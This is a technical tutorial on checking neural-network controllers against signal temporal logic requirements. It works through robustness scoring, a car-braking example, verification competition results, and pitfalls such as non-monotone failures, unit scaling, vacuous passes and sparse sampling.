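# Testing learned control components against signal temporal logic specifications

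## What is being tested and what a test can certify

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed or its distance from an obstacle. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, records the system in simulation or on a test track, and computes from the recording whether the system met the requirement and by how much. The method suits control systems with a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. An engineer can rarely work out from a network's weights how it will brake on a wet road, so approval depends heavily on tests. A few tests can establish a lot if a component that fails at one level of difficulty also fails at every harder level, but learned components often fail in less regular patterns.

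### From program logic to signals

Temporal logic began in philosophy, with Arthur Prior's work in the 1950s on statements such as "it will be the case that". Amir Pnueli brought it to computer science in 1977 with linear temporal logic, whose formulas constrain the order of events in a program. A formula can require, for instance, that every request eventually receives an answer. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) points out that "eventually" sets no limit on the wait, which is a weakness in practice. Koymans's metric temporal logic added time bounds in 1990, but its basic statements were still either true or false, while speeds and voltages are real numbers.

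In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Nickovic (2004) took a time-bounded fragment of an existing real-time logic and added a fixed translation from continuous values to true-or-false statements, typically a comparison with a threshold. Their software turned each formula into a monitor, a program that reads a finite recorded signal and returns a verdict. They ran the prototype on simulation traces from Matlab/Simulink.

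Maler and Ničković took their industrial case studies from memory chips. A typical requirement in their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, is that a signal stays below 6 in absolute value throughout and that, whenever a trigger rises, the signal drops below 1 within 600 time units and remains there for at least 300. Simulating a few nanoseconds of such a circuit can take hours or days, and proofs about continuous systems were harder still, so they settled for checking one recorded behaviour at a time. The same approach appealed to people who build cars, aircraft and robots. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes STL as widely used for validating cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical machinery interact over time.

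### The closed loop and its parameters

A control system has a plant, which is the physical part (the car, its brakes, the road), and a controller, which reads the plant's state at regular intervals and returns a command. The closed loop is the two running together. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, write it as

s(k+1) = f(s(k), u(k)), with u(k) = η(s(k)),

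where s(k) is the state at step k, u(k) the command, η the neural network and f the plant. Starting from s(0) and applying the rule K times gives a run, the sequence s(0), …, s(K). Each command changes the state that the network receives next. Small errors can therefore add up, and a network that scores well on a fixed set of examples can still steer the loop into states that its training data never covered. For this reason the requirement applies to the run and not to the network's separate outputs.

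A run depends on both operating conditions and component settings. A tester can vary operating conditions, such as road friction, the initial gap and sensor delay, in simulation, but nobody chooses them on the road. The designer fixes component settings, such as a braking margin and a confidence threshold, before release. A certificate has to hold across a whole range or distribution of operating conditions, but the designer needs only one good combination of settings.

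A tester can combine the operating conditions and the settings into one parameter vector. The simulator turns this vector into a run, and the requirement determines whether the run passes or fails, usually through a number called the robustness, which is positive for a pass and negative for a violation. If the simulator contains random elements such as sensor noise, the tester can include the noise values among the operating conditions so that the same vector always yields the same verdict.

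### A car braking for an obstacle

One example will carry the numbers. A car starts 40 m from a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. Road friction μ is the operating condition. Full braking slows the car at μg, with g = 9.81 m/s², so from 10 m/s the car needs

D(μ) = 10² / (2μg) ≈ 5.1/μ metres

to stop: 7.3 m on a dry road with μ = 0.7, and 17 m on a slippery one with μ = 0.3. The learned controller estimates this distance from its sensor readings and applies the brakes fully once the gap has shrunk to the estimate plus a braking margin m. The margin is the component setting, here 2 m. A run passes if the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

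With instant reactions, the outcome comes down to the gap left at the end:

gap left = min(40, estimate + m) − D(μ).

A negative value is how much more road the car needed to stop. Below a friction coefficient of about 0.127, the stopping distance exceeds 40 m, so no controller can pass, whatever the margin. A requirement to stop "on any road" therefore can't be met, and the range of frictions a test is meant to cover should be stated first.

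### Proving, falsifying, certifying

The most ambitious aim is to prove that all runs pass. Hashemi and colleagues define this as showing that robustness is positive for every initial state in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many states, so simulation alone cannot prove this. The proof has to use the plant's equations and the network's weights.

Falsification needs only one parameter vector whose run violates the requirement. Such a run is conclusive, at least for the simulated system, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no violation exists. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees for that reason. Time bounds help falsification. No finite recording can refute the requirement that the car eventually stop, since it might stop later, but a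 ten-second recording can refute the requirement that it stop within ten seconds.

Certification lies between the two. It uses finitely many runs to support a limited claim about all possible runs, such as "with 95% confidence, at most 1 run in 100 fails when friction follows the distribution measured on these roads". The confidence level and the distribution are part of the claim, so it no longer applies if winter changes the distribution. The claim bounds the failure probability, which Corso and colleagues define as the expected share of runs that fail under a stated model of the disturbances. They also describe a looser practice in which testers deem a system safe if "adequate exploration" has found no failure, a judgment that depends on what counts as adequate.

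### How far proof reaches in 2026

Feedback makes proof hard in principle. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every neural-network control loop, whether it ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even for trivial plants and for networks of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs. Because the network's output returns as its input, the loop can simulate a simple computer with memory, so deciding whether it reaches a state amounts to deciding whether a program halts. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that the problem stays undecidable under a time limit when the plant is nonlinear, and that checking a property of a standard ReLU network without a plant is already NP-hard.

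Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the loop can reach and possibly others. If this set contains no forbidden states, the proof is complete. If it does contain some, the loop may actually reach them, or they may be there only because of the over-approximation. For example, a verifier that stores the braking car's gap and speed as two separate ranges has to allow for a car that is both fast and close to the obstacle, although no actual run contains one. *POLAR-Express* (2023) identifies tracking how the state variables depend on one another through network and plant over many steps as the remedy, and as part of what makes the analysis difficult.

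*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of an annual friendly competition, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmark problems. The table gives the seconds each tool took to reach a proof on some of these problems.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | no proof | no proof |
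| Robot navigation, training on sets of states | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | no proof | 67 | no proof | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The car-following problem is similar to the braking example. A lead car suddenly slows, and the car behind is controlled by a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each. For the next 5 seconds, the following car must stay back by at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does, though immrax treated the controller as acting continuously instead of every 0.1 s. The proofs cover only a 0.2 m/s range of starting speeds for each car.

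The tools quickly reach their limits on other benchmarks. On CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart with 500 control steps in 10 seconds, CORA succeeded only after the set of starting states was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. On the docking spacecraft, simulations looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew out of control. No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the lists of proved, refuted and open cases barely changed from 2025, although JuliaReach became considerably faster. The most encouraging result was on the navigation benchmark, where CORA needed 412 seconds for a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds for one trained using whole sets of states. A designer who wants a proof can therefore train the controller in a way that makes verification easier.

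These tools may well be able to handle a small braking network with known plant equations. They cannot handle a component that reads camera images through millions of weights, or one whose plant exists only as simulator code that nobody can analyse. Testers then have to treat the system as a black box, which they can run but not inspect. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), from a sister category at the same workshop, compares tools that search for failing runs in such systems.

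### Monotone failures

Black-box testers can still cover infinitely many conditions with one run if they know that failures are monotone in a parameter, meaning that whenever one value fails, every more severe value fails too. If a run passes at one value, they can then conclude that every milder value also passes.

Picture friction as a line from 0.1 at the icy end to 0.8 at the dry end, and suppose the car passes at 0.3. If lower friction is always worse, that one test settles everything from 0.3 upwards. Now suppose instead that on every road with friction between 0.35 and 0.5 the network outputs the dry-road estimate of 7.3 m, perhaps because its training data held few wet roads, and that it is accurate elsewhere. With the 2 m margin the outcomes are these:

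| Friction | Distance needed (m) | Network's estimate (m) | Braking begins at gap (m) | Gap left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 12.7 | 7.3 | 9.3 | −3.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

The car passes on the slippery road and on the dry one, but at a friction coefficient of 0.4 it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. It fails at coefficients from 0.35 to 0.5 and on ice, where the coefficient is below 0.127. A margin of 7.5 m would prevent the failures between 0.35 and 0.5, but no margin would prevent those on ice.

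The mistake can make a sensible test procedure give a wrong answer. When failures are monotone, bisection finds their boundary in a few runs by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a failing and a passing value. Starting here between 0.1 and 0.8, it converges to 0.5 and suggests that every lower friction fails. Starting between 0.05 and 0.6, it converges to 0.127 and suggests that every higher friction passes, which is false across the whole band. Neither search runs a test that contradicts its conclusion, so the error goes unnoticed.

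With several parameters, severity is only a partial order. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, orient each parameter so that larger means more extreme, with the mildest condition at the origin. They call a failure set S orthogonally monotone if, whenever x lies in S and x′ is at least as large as x in every coordinate, x′ also lies in S. If S has this property, each passing test rules out failures in the rectangular box between the origin and the tested point, and several passing tests rule out failures in the union of their boxes. In the braking example, a pass at friction 0.3 with a sensor delay of 0.1 s would cover all higher frictions combined with all shorter delays. It would not cover a friction of 0.25 with a delay of 0.05 s, because the friction is more severe even though the delay is milder.

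Failures can look monotone in the cases examined without being monotone overall. One problem in the 2026 competition involves an aircraft collision-avoidance network and uses four initial vertical speeds of −19.5, −22.5, −25.5 and −28.5 ft/s. When the simulated pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, the first two cases pass and the last two fail. Monotone failures would produce this pattern, but nobody examined the speeds between these four.

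Arief and colleagues call monotonicity an intuitive assumption that appears to hold in some safety-critical settings, and they state that their method gives no guarantee when applied directly to tasks without it. Their driving test, which they judge close to monotone, used the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written car-following rule. There is less reason to expect monotonicity from a neural network, since the function that a ReLU network computes is generally not monotone. Less grip physically means a longer stopping distance, but that relationship does not guarantee anything about the network's estimate.

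## Writing the requirement and computing its robustness

Before anyone can search for failures, a program has to be able to judge a single run. "The car stops before it reaches the obstacle" leaves open how close the car may come and how long it may take. A stricter version settles both: for 8 s the gap stays at least 2 m, and at some moment in those 8 s the speed is at most 0.1 m/s. In STL it reads

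G[0,8](gap ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,8](speed ≤ 0.1).

G means "always" (globally), F means "eventually" (finally), ∧ means "and", and the brackets give the time window in seconds.

### The grammar and the scoring rules

The smallest formulas are predicates, which are inequalities f(s) > 0 or f(s) ≥ 0 on the signals s. For "gap ≥ 2", f is gap − 2. Larger formulas follow the grammar

φ ::= f(s) > 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | G[a,b] φ | F[a,b] φ | φ U[a,b] φ,

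where each φ on the right can be any formula, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and U means "until". Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that computes robustness and gets by with fewer basic operators. F[a,b] φ is the same as "true until φ", and G[a,b] φ is the same as "not eventually not φ".

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replaced the truth values of metric temporal logic with distances, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, treated STL in the same spirit. Every formula gets a number ρ at every time t, its robustness:

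| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness ρ at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(s) > 0 | f(s(t)) is positive | f(s(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | both hold at t | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one holds at t | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment from t+a to t+b | smallest ρ(φ, t′) in that window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment from t+a to t+b | largest ρ(φ, t′) in that window |
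| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some t′ in that window, and φ holds from t until t′ | largest value, over t′, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′) |

The robustness of the whole run is the value at time 0. An implication φ → ψ ("whenever φ, then ψ") is shorthand for ¬φ ∨ ψ, so its robustness is max(−ρ(φ), ρ(ψ)). Robustness is quick to compute because G and F only need a minimum or maximum over a window that slides along the recording. *Specification and Efficient Monitoring Beyond STL* cites these efficient algorithms as one of the language's attractions.

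### A run scored by hand

Suppose the controller brakes gradually, and a recording with one sample every 2 s looks like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 40 | 22.5 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| gap − 2 | 38 | 20.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Speed (m/s) | 10 | 7.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 − speed | −9.9 | −7.4 | −3.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The always-part takes the smallest gap margin, which is 3. The eventually-part takes the largest speed margin, which is 0.1. The "and" takes the smaller of the two, so the run scores 0.1 and passes. An engineer unsure about the 2 m limit could leave it as an unknown constant, and this run would satisfy the formula for any value up to 5 m.

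The requirement could instead use "until", as in (gap ≥ 2) U[0,8] (speed ≤ 0.1). The speed is low enough only at the last sample, where the rule gives min(0.1, 4) = 0.1. The score is the same, but the requirement is weaker because it no longer applies once the car has stopped. A car that stops at 6 s and then creeps into the obstacle satisfies it.

### What the number guarantees

By definition, the sign of the robustness determines whether a predicate passes or fails. The same holds for larger formulas because changing the sign turns a pass into a failure, a minimum is positive exactly when all its entries are, and a maximum is positive exactly when at least one entry is.

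A run with a robustness of exactly zero may satisfy or violate the requirement. The controller in the friction table, with its 2 m margin and an accurate estimate, stops exactly 2 m short of the obstacle. Its run satisfies "gap ≥ 2" and violates "gap > 2", yet both formulas give a robustness of 0. Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues (2019) note in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* that the boundary can contain both satisfying and violating runs. A cautious tester counts zero as a failure or records the true-or-false verdict separately.

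The size of the robustness value matters too. Fainekos and Pappas measure each predicate by the distance from the signal's current value to the nearest value that would change the predicate's truth. They prove that if a run has robustness ε > 0, every signal that stays closer than ε to it at all times also satisfies the formula. The actual distance to violation may be larger, since robustness is only a lower bound. For instance, every gap satisfies "gap > 10 or gap < 11", but a gap of 10.5 m has a robustness of only 0.5.

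For general predicates the tube needs a scaling factor. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, prove that robustness is Lipschitz continuous in the signal, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the signal. If every predicate function is Lipschitz, then for any two bounded continuous signals x and y

|ρ(φ, x) − ρ(φ, y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖∞,

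where ‖x − y‖∞ is the largest difference between the signals at any time. The proof goes by induction on the formula:

- For a predicate, the inequality is the assumption itself, with the predicate's own constant as L.
- Negation changes the sign of both values and leaves their difference as large as before.
- For "and", the proof uses |min(a₁, a₂) − min(b₁, b₂)| ≤ max(|a₁ − b₁|, |a₂ − b₂|). To see why, let the first minimum be the smaller one and let aᵢ attain it. The second minimum is at most bᵢ, so the two differ by at most bᵢ − aᵢ. The same argument works for "or" with the maximum.
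- G, F and U only take minima and maxima over more values, so they don't increase the constant either.

L can therefore be the largest constant among the predicates, and a run with positive robustness r has a safe tube of radius r/L. Writing the gap predicate in centimetres, as 100·gap − 200 ≥ 0, raises its margin in the example from 3 to 300, but it also raises L from 1 to 100, so the tube's radius stays 3 m.

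With the tube, one test can cover many operating conditions. Fainekos and Pappas observe that if all nearby conditions produce signals within δ of the recorded one, and the robustness exceeds δ, then all those runs pass. But the tester needs a value for δ, which the theorem doesn't supply. δ depends on how fast the signal changes with the road, and the theorem limits only how fast robustness changes with the signal. In the braking example, raising the friction coefficient from 0.34 to 0.36 moves the network into its faulty band and changes the final gap from 2.0 m to −4.9 m.

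### When one signal hides another

The score of 0.1 in the worked example reveals almost nothing about the gap. A car that doesn't reverse has a speed of at least zero, so neither the speed margin nor the score for the whole formula can exceed 0.1. A car that stops 5 m from the obstacle gets the same score of 0.1 as one that stops 2.2 m away, so the difference between them gives no guidance to a search that tries to lower the score.

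The choice of units determines which signal dominates. With speed in millimetres per second, the speed margin of the same run becomes 100, and the score becomes 3. With the gap in kilometres, the score becomes 0.003. Changing the units never changes the verdict. Researchers call this dependence on units the scale problem. It arises wherever a minimum or maximum compares margins of different sizes, and it is in addition to the kinks in min and max that differentiable versions of robustness smooth out.

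Ferrère and colleagues show how the choice of units can affect a search. They tested an engine controller against the requirement that the air-to-fuel ratio stay within 1% of its target of 14.7 for 2 s after a sudden pedal movement of more than 10 degrees. With the pedal angle in degrees, a search guided by ordinary robustness found a violation. They then expressed the angle in revolutions, which turned the threshold of 10 degrees into 0.028. Whenever the pedal was not moving, the trigger condition was now 0.028 short of its threshold, and this distance determined the robustness of the whole run, however large the pedal step was. All 100 iterations scored 0.028, and the search found no violation.

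Flags make the problem worse. In a hydrogen fuel cell model from the same paper, a true-or-false signal switched the requirement on, and the robustness was 0.5 for every passing run in the parameter study and −0.5 for every failing one. The way an engineer writes a condition also matters. Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, point out that an if-then-else has two logically equivalent translations whose robustness can differ. Take the rule that a car stays below 50 km/h in third gear or lower and below 200 km/h otherwise, and a car doing 20 km/h in second gear:

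- "(low gear and below 50) or (high gear and below 200)" scores 1, the distance to the gear threshold.
- "(low gear → below 50) and (high gear → below 200)" scores 30, the distance to the speed limit that applies.

Both verdicts are correct, but only the second score changes as the car speeds up.

QB-robustness, which combines quantitative and Boolean evaluation, computes numbers along only one branch of the formula and judges the other branches true or false, so it doesn't need to compare margins. The result is −∞ if another part of an "and" is false, and +∞ if another part of an "or" is true. In the braking example, the speed part is true, so following the gap branch gives 3, and a stop at 2.2 m would give 0.2. The sign still decides the verdict, but the search must choose which branch to follow, so it tries several and spends more effort on those where the score falls fastest.

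Rescaling the signals by hand is simpler but unreliable. One experiment used a requirement that a car's speed stay below 135 and its engine speed below 4,780 rpm. Multiplying the car's speed by 100, which puts both numbers in the thousands, gave the worst search results of all the factors tried. The best results came from scaling the car's speed down, even though this widens the gap between the two numbers.

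### Two requirements for neural controllers

The benchmark collection of Khandait and colleagues includes a neural network that holds a magnet in the air at a commanded height. The command Ref varies between 1 and 3, Pos is the magnet's actual position, and the requirement is

The requirement is G[1,37]( |Pos − Ref| > α + β|Ref| → F[0,2] G[0,1] ¬(α + β|Ref| ≤ |Pos − Ref|) ), with α = 0.005 and β = 0.03. Whenever the error |Pos − Ref| exceeds α + β|Ref| at a time between 1 and 37, it must drop below that bound within 2 time units and then stay below it for at least 1 time unit.

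It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- α + β|Ref| is the tolerance, which is 0.065 for a command of 2.
- ¬(α + β|Ref| ≤ |Pos − Ref|) means that the error is smaller than the tolerance.
- G[0,1] asks for this during a full second.
- F[0,2] asks for such a second to begin within the next 2 s.
- The part before the arrow restricts the demand to moments when the magnet is outside the tolerance.
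- G[1,37] applies the rule at every moment from 1 s to 37 s.

Whenever the magnet is off target, it must return within 2 s and then stay on target for 1 s. The last check begins at 37 s and can need another 3 s of data, so the simulation lasts 40 s.

If the command jumps from 1 to 2 while the magnet is at 1, the error exceeds the tolerance by 0.935. If the magnet then settles in time and its largest error during the required second is 0.02, the rule's robustness at the moment of the jump is max(−0.935, 0.065 − 0.02) = 0.045. A run's robustness can't exceed its smallest tolerance, which is 0.035 if the command ever equals 1 during the checked period. In that case, a robustness of 0.03 is close to the maximum, even though it looks like a narrow pass.

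The second requirement concerns a steam condenser under a recurrent neural network, which is a network with internal memory:

G[30,35](87 ≤ pressure ∧ pressure ≤ 87.5).

The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 throughout the last 5 s of a 35 s run. The robustness is the smallest distance to either limit during those 5 s, so it is at most 0.25, reached when the pressure stays at 87.25 the whole time. The formula does not constrain the first 30 s, so a controller that let the pressure swing wildly at the start would pass if it settled in time. An engineer who cares about the start would need to add a clause. Samples are 0.01 s apart, and one sample outside the limits in the last 5 s fails the run.

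### Passing because the trigger never fired

An implication holds whenever its left side is false, so a run can satisfy "whenever X happens, the system responds" simply because X never happened. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. In Ferrère and colleagues' example from the engine controller, the pedal rose by 9.95 degrees, just short of the 10 that trigger the requirement. The run would have passed whatever the air-to-fuel ratio was, so its robustness of 0.08 is not a safety margin of the controller, although it looks like one.

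Their interface-aware STL requires the engineer to declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs, and it computes two numbers from the same formula. Output robustness treats the inputs as fixed. A predicate on inputs alone scores +∞ if true and −∞ if false, so only the output margins count. Input vacuity keeps the input margins and sets every predicate that involves an output to 0. For the pedal run, output robustness is infinite, which indicates that the test did not constrain the controller's behavior. Input vacuity is 0.05, the distance by which the pedal missed the trigger.

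The two numbers also help with failing runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the requirement that a grant signal reach 3 within 5 time units whenever a request signal reaches 3. In one of their runs, the request is 1 above its threshold and the grant stays 2 below its threshold. Ordinary robustness is −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the formula is to lower the request until it no longer requires a grant. Output robustness is −2, which measures how far the system was from responding. When guided by output robustness, the search that got stuck on revolutions found a violation after 88 iterations.

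These declarations miss a version of the problem that arises with learned components. Suppose the braking requirement is that the car stops within 5 s whenever the network's detection confidence exceeds 0.5. A network whose confidence never rises above 0.3 passes with a robustness of at least 0.2, even if the car drives into the obstacle. Because the confidence is an output of the component under test, output robustness stays finite and input vacuity is 0, the value for a meaningful test. The engineer has to rewrite the trigger to use the obstacle's actual position instead of the network's confidence.

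### What the recording leaves out

A monitor computes robustness only from the samples. If a cyclist crosses in front of the braking car, the gap to the nearest object might fall from 11 m at 4 s to 1 m at 5 s, then rise to 6 m at 6 s. The samples, taken every 2 s, would be the same as before, so the always-part would still score 3, although its true value would be −1.

Sampling can only overestimate the score of a simple "always" formula, because it takes the minimum over too few moments, and can only underestimate the score of a simple "eventually" formula, which uses the maximum instead. For nested formulas such as the magnet requirement, the error can go either way.

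Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which a sampled verdict also holds in continuous time. The main one is that the signal must not change more between samples than the robustness allows. If the gap changes by at most 10 m/s and is sampled every 2 s, every moment is within 1 s of a sample, so the gap may be up to 10 m smaller than recorded. A margin of 3 m is then too small to show that the requirement holds between samples. Khandait and colleagues use a 0.01 s step for all their benchmarks except the synthetic ones, for which they list no step. At 0.01 s, the same gap could be at most 0.05 m smaller than recorded.

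Short time windows also need dense samples. One of the transmission benchmarks expresses "at the next moment" as F[0.001,0.1]. With a sample every 2 s, that window usually contains no sample. Under the usual convention, which Fainekos and Pappas follow, the maximum over an empty set is −∞ and the minimum is +∞, so an "always" over an empty window passes with infinite robustness.

A recording that ends too early has a similar effect. The definition in RTAMT covers only the part of each window that lies inside the recording, so G[0,8] applied to 5 s of data checks only those 5 s. The same paper shows how to compute the recording length a formula needs by adding the upper time limits along the deepest chain of nested operators. For the magnet this gives 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 s. A tester can check that the recording is at least this long before trusting a pass.

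RTAMT has a dense-time mode for samples at irregular intervals, but this mode assumes that each value stays constant until the next sample, so it would miss the cyclist too. The library works with recorded files, Matlab/Simulink and the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots. It can also monitor a running system. Because "eventually within 5 s" depends on future values, the monitor rewrites the formula in terms of past values and gives its verdict 5 s late. That delay is harmless in testing but matters if the monitor must trigger an emergency stop.

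### How long a violation lasts

Because "always" takes the minimum over time, its robustness depends only on the worst moment. A car that comes 0.5 m too close scores −0.5 whether it stays there for a tenth of a second or 3 s.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues address this with Valued Booleans, pairs of an explicit truth value and a non-negative number. The pair keeps "true with 0" apart from "false with 0", which resolves the ambiguity at zero. It also lets the engineer choose how to combine the numbers without any risk to the verdict. One choice reproduces the ordinary minimum and maximum. The other is additive:

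- If both parts of an "and" are true with values x and y, the result is true with 1/(1/x + 1/y).
- If both are false, the result is false with x + y.
- If only one is false, the result is false with that part's value.

For "always", the additive rule integrates a continuous violation over time. The brief intrusion then has a severity of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the long one 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The additive rule also reduces the scale problem. For the hand-scored run, combining the margins of 3 and 0.1 gives 0.097. If the car had stopped at 2.2 m, the result would be 0.067, so the gap now affects the score. To discourage vacuous tests, the additive implication multiplies the value of its left side by a constant, which leads the search to make the trigger true first.

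Additive scores can also mislead. Suppose two runs of 50 s both pass. The first has a margin of 3 for 49 s and 1 for one second, and the second has a margin of 10 for 49 s and 0.2 for one second. The second comes much closer to failing, but the additive rule gives it the higher score, 0.101 against 0.058, because the long stretch with a large margin outweighs the near miss. The ordinary minimum ranks the two correctly. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues conclude from their benchmarks that the better choice depends on both the system and the requirement.

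Another option for "eventually" is to compute the best score up to each possible deadline in the window, count negative values as zero, and take the average. An earlier stop then scores higher, with 0.05 for a car that stops after 4 s of the 8 s window and 0.025 for one that stops after 6 s. However, a plain average of margins can hide a violation. If the last gap in the example were 1 m instead of 5 m, the gap margins would average 14.1 even though the run fails. Any averaged score should therefore be reported with the exact verdict.

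### Many runs and many rules

A regulator judging a controller usually has many runs to check against several rules. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for robot controllers that the regulator can run but not inspect. For each rule, the procedure computes the robustness of every run and summarises the results in three numbers: the total robustness, the lowest robustness, and the average robustness of the failing runs. The paper defines the total as a sum, but the totals it reports are averages over the runs.

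They tried this on a controller for the racing game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. After a first evaluation, the designers changed the training rewards, retrained the controllers and evaluated them again. Each cell shows the value before and after retraining.

| Rule | Runs that pass (%) | Worst run | Average failing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: speed below 90 km/h | 30 → 83 | −12 → −10 | −11.45 → −5.25 |
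| Kart: back on track within 60 steps | 8 → 99 | −19 → −19 | −19 → −19 |
| Kart: no acceleration until a sharp turn levels out | 87 → 95 | −2.14 → −2.14 | −1.56 → −2.13 |
| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9 → 36 | −0.03 → −0.03 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18 → 54 | −1.66 → −0.88 | −0.48 → −0.31 |
| Robot: leave an obstacle's vicinity within 50 steps | 45 → 67 | −0.23 → −0.22 | −0.14 → −0.13 |

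The pass rates rose by an average of 39.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is 43.8 because it counts a rise of 53 points for the sharp-turn rule, while the paper's table gives 27. More runs passed under every rule, but the worst run improved under only three of the six. An average over all runs can hide severe failures. Under the track rule, average robustness rose from −17.4 to 0.8, but the 1% of runs that still failed were as bad as before. Under the acceleration rule, the average failure became more severe because a smaller share of the remaining failures were mild.

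Sakano and colleagues recommend retraining when all three measures have large negative values. If the worst run scores far below the average failing run, which suggests rare but severe failures, they recommend examining edge cases more closely. The regulator can also compare controllers by giving each rule a weight, for example more for collisions than for tyre wear, and adding up the weighted scores.

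That sum also has the scale problem, because a violation of −12 km/h and one of −0.03 in turning rate have no common unit. Each weight therefore both converts units and reflects a judgment of importance. Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that robustness has no common scale across formulas, and they set separate thresholds for "mild" and "severe" in each of their two settings. A regulator who wants safety rules to take priority regardless of units could compare controllers on the collision rule first and use the other rules only to break ties. The procedure also doesn't specify which conditions to test. The kart runs all used one track without other vehicles, and they differed only through randomness in the controller's choices.

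## Making robustness differentiable

Exact robustness scores one run, but finding a worse run or training a better controller also requires knowing which changes would move the score. With two or three operating conditions, trial and error can find those changes. A neural network may have millions of weights, so training uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the score with respect to each weight. *LogiC-Diff* (2026), which trains learned components of cyber-physical systems, defines exact robustness in the usual way but trains on a smooth replacement, because the minimum and maximum in the exact definition are not differentiable.

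### What a minimum does to a gradient

The min and max functions have kinks. For example, max(x, −x) has slope 1 to the right of zero, slope −1 to the left, and no slope at zero. A gradient method that tries to minimise it from x = 0.2 with a step of 0.4 jumps back and forth between 0.2 and −0.2 without settling. The same happens to robustness when two margins are nearly equal and alternate as the smallest.

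The other obstacle is that the gradient is nonzero at only one sample. The hand-scored run of the braking car had a robustness of 0.1, which came from the speed at 8 s. The derivative of robustness with respect to that speed is −1, and the derivative with respect to each of the other nine recorded values is zero. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, call this "locality" and use "masking" for the related case in which one part of a formula hides another, as the speed hid the gap in this run.

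Optimisers can avoid gradients by encoding each minimum and maximum with integer variables. According to *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020), this gives exact answers for linear systems with linear predicates, but it needs a new integer variable for every predicate at every time step, and computing time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. The method cannot handle a neural controller in a nonlinear plant.

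### Log-sum-exp and its error

In 2017 Pant, Abbas and Mangharam proposed replacing each maximum and minimum in the robustness rules by a log-sum-exp:

smax(a₁, …, aₘ) = (1/k) · log( exp(k·a₁) + … + exp(k·aₘ) )

smin(a₁, …, aₘ) = −(1/k) · log( exp(−k·a₁) + … + exp(−k·aₘ) )

Here m is the number of arguments and k > 0 is the sharpness. The largest argument dominates the first sum and the smallest dominates the second, more strongly as k grows. Both functions are smooth. The partial derivative of smax with respect to aᵢ is exp(k·aᵢ) divided by the first sum, so the partial derivatives are all positive and add up to 1, and every sample contributes to the gradient.

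The error bound takes two lines. Let M be the largest argument. The sum in smax has m positive terms, one of which equals exp(k·M) and none of which exceeds it, so

exp(k·M) ≤ sum ≤ m · exp(k·M).

Taking logarithms and dividing by k gives M ≤ smax ≤ M + log(m)/k. smax reaches the upper bound when all arguments are equal. Similarly, smin is never above the true minimum and is at most log(m)/k below it.

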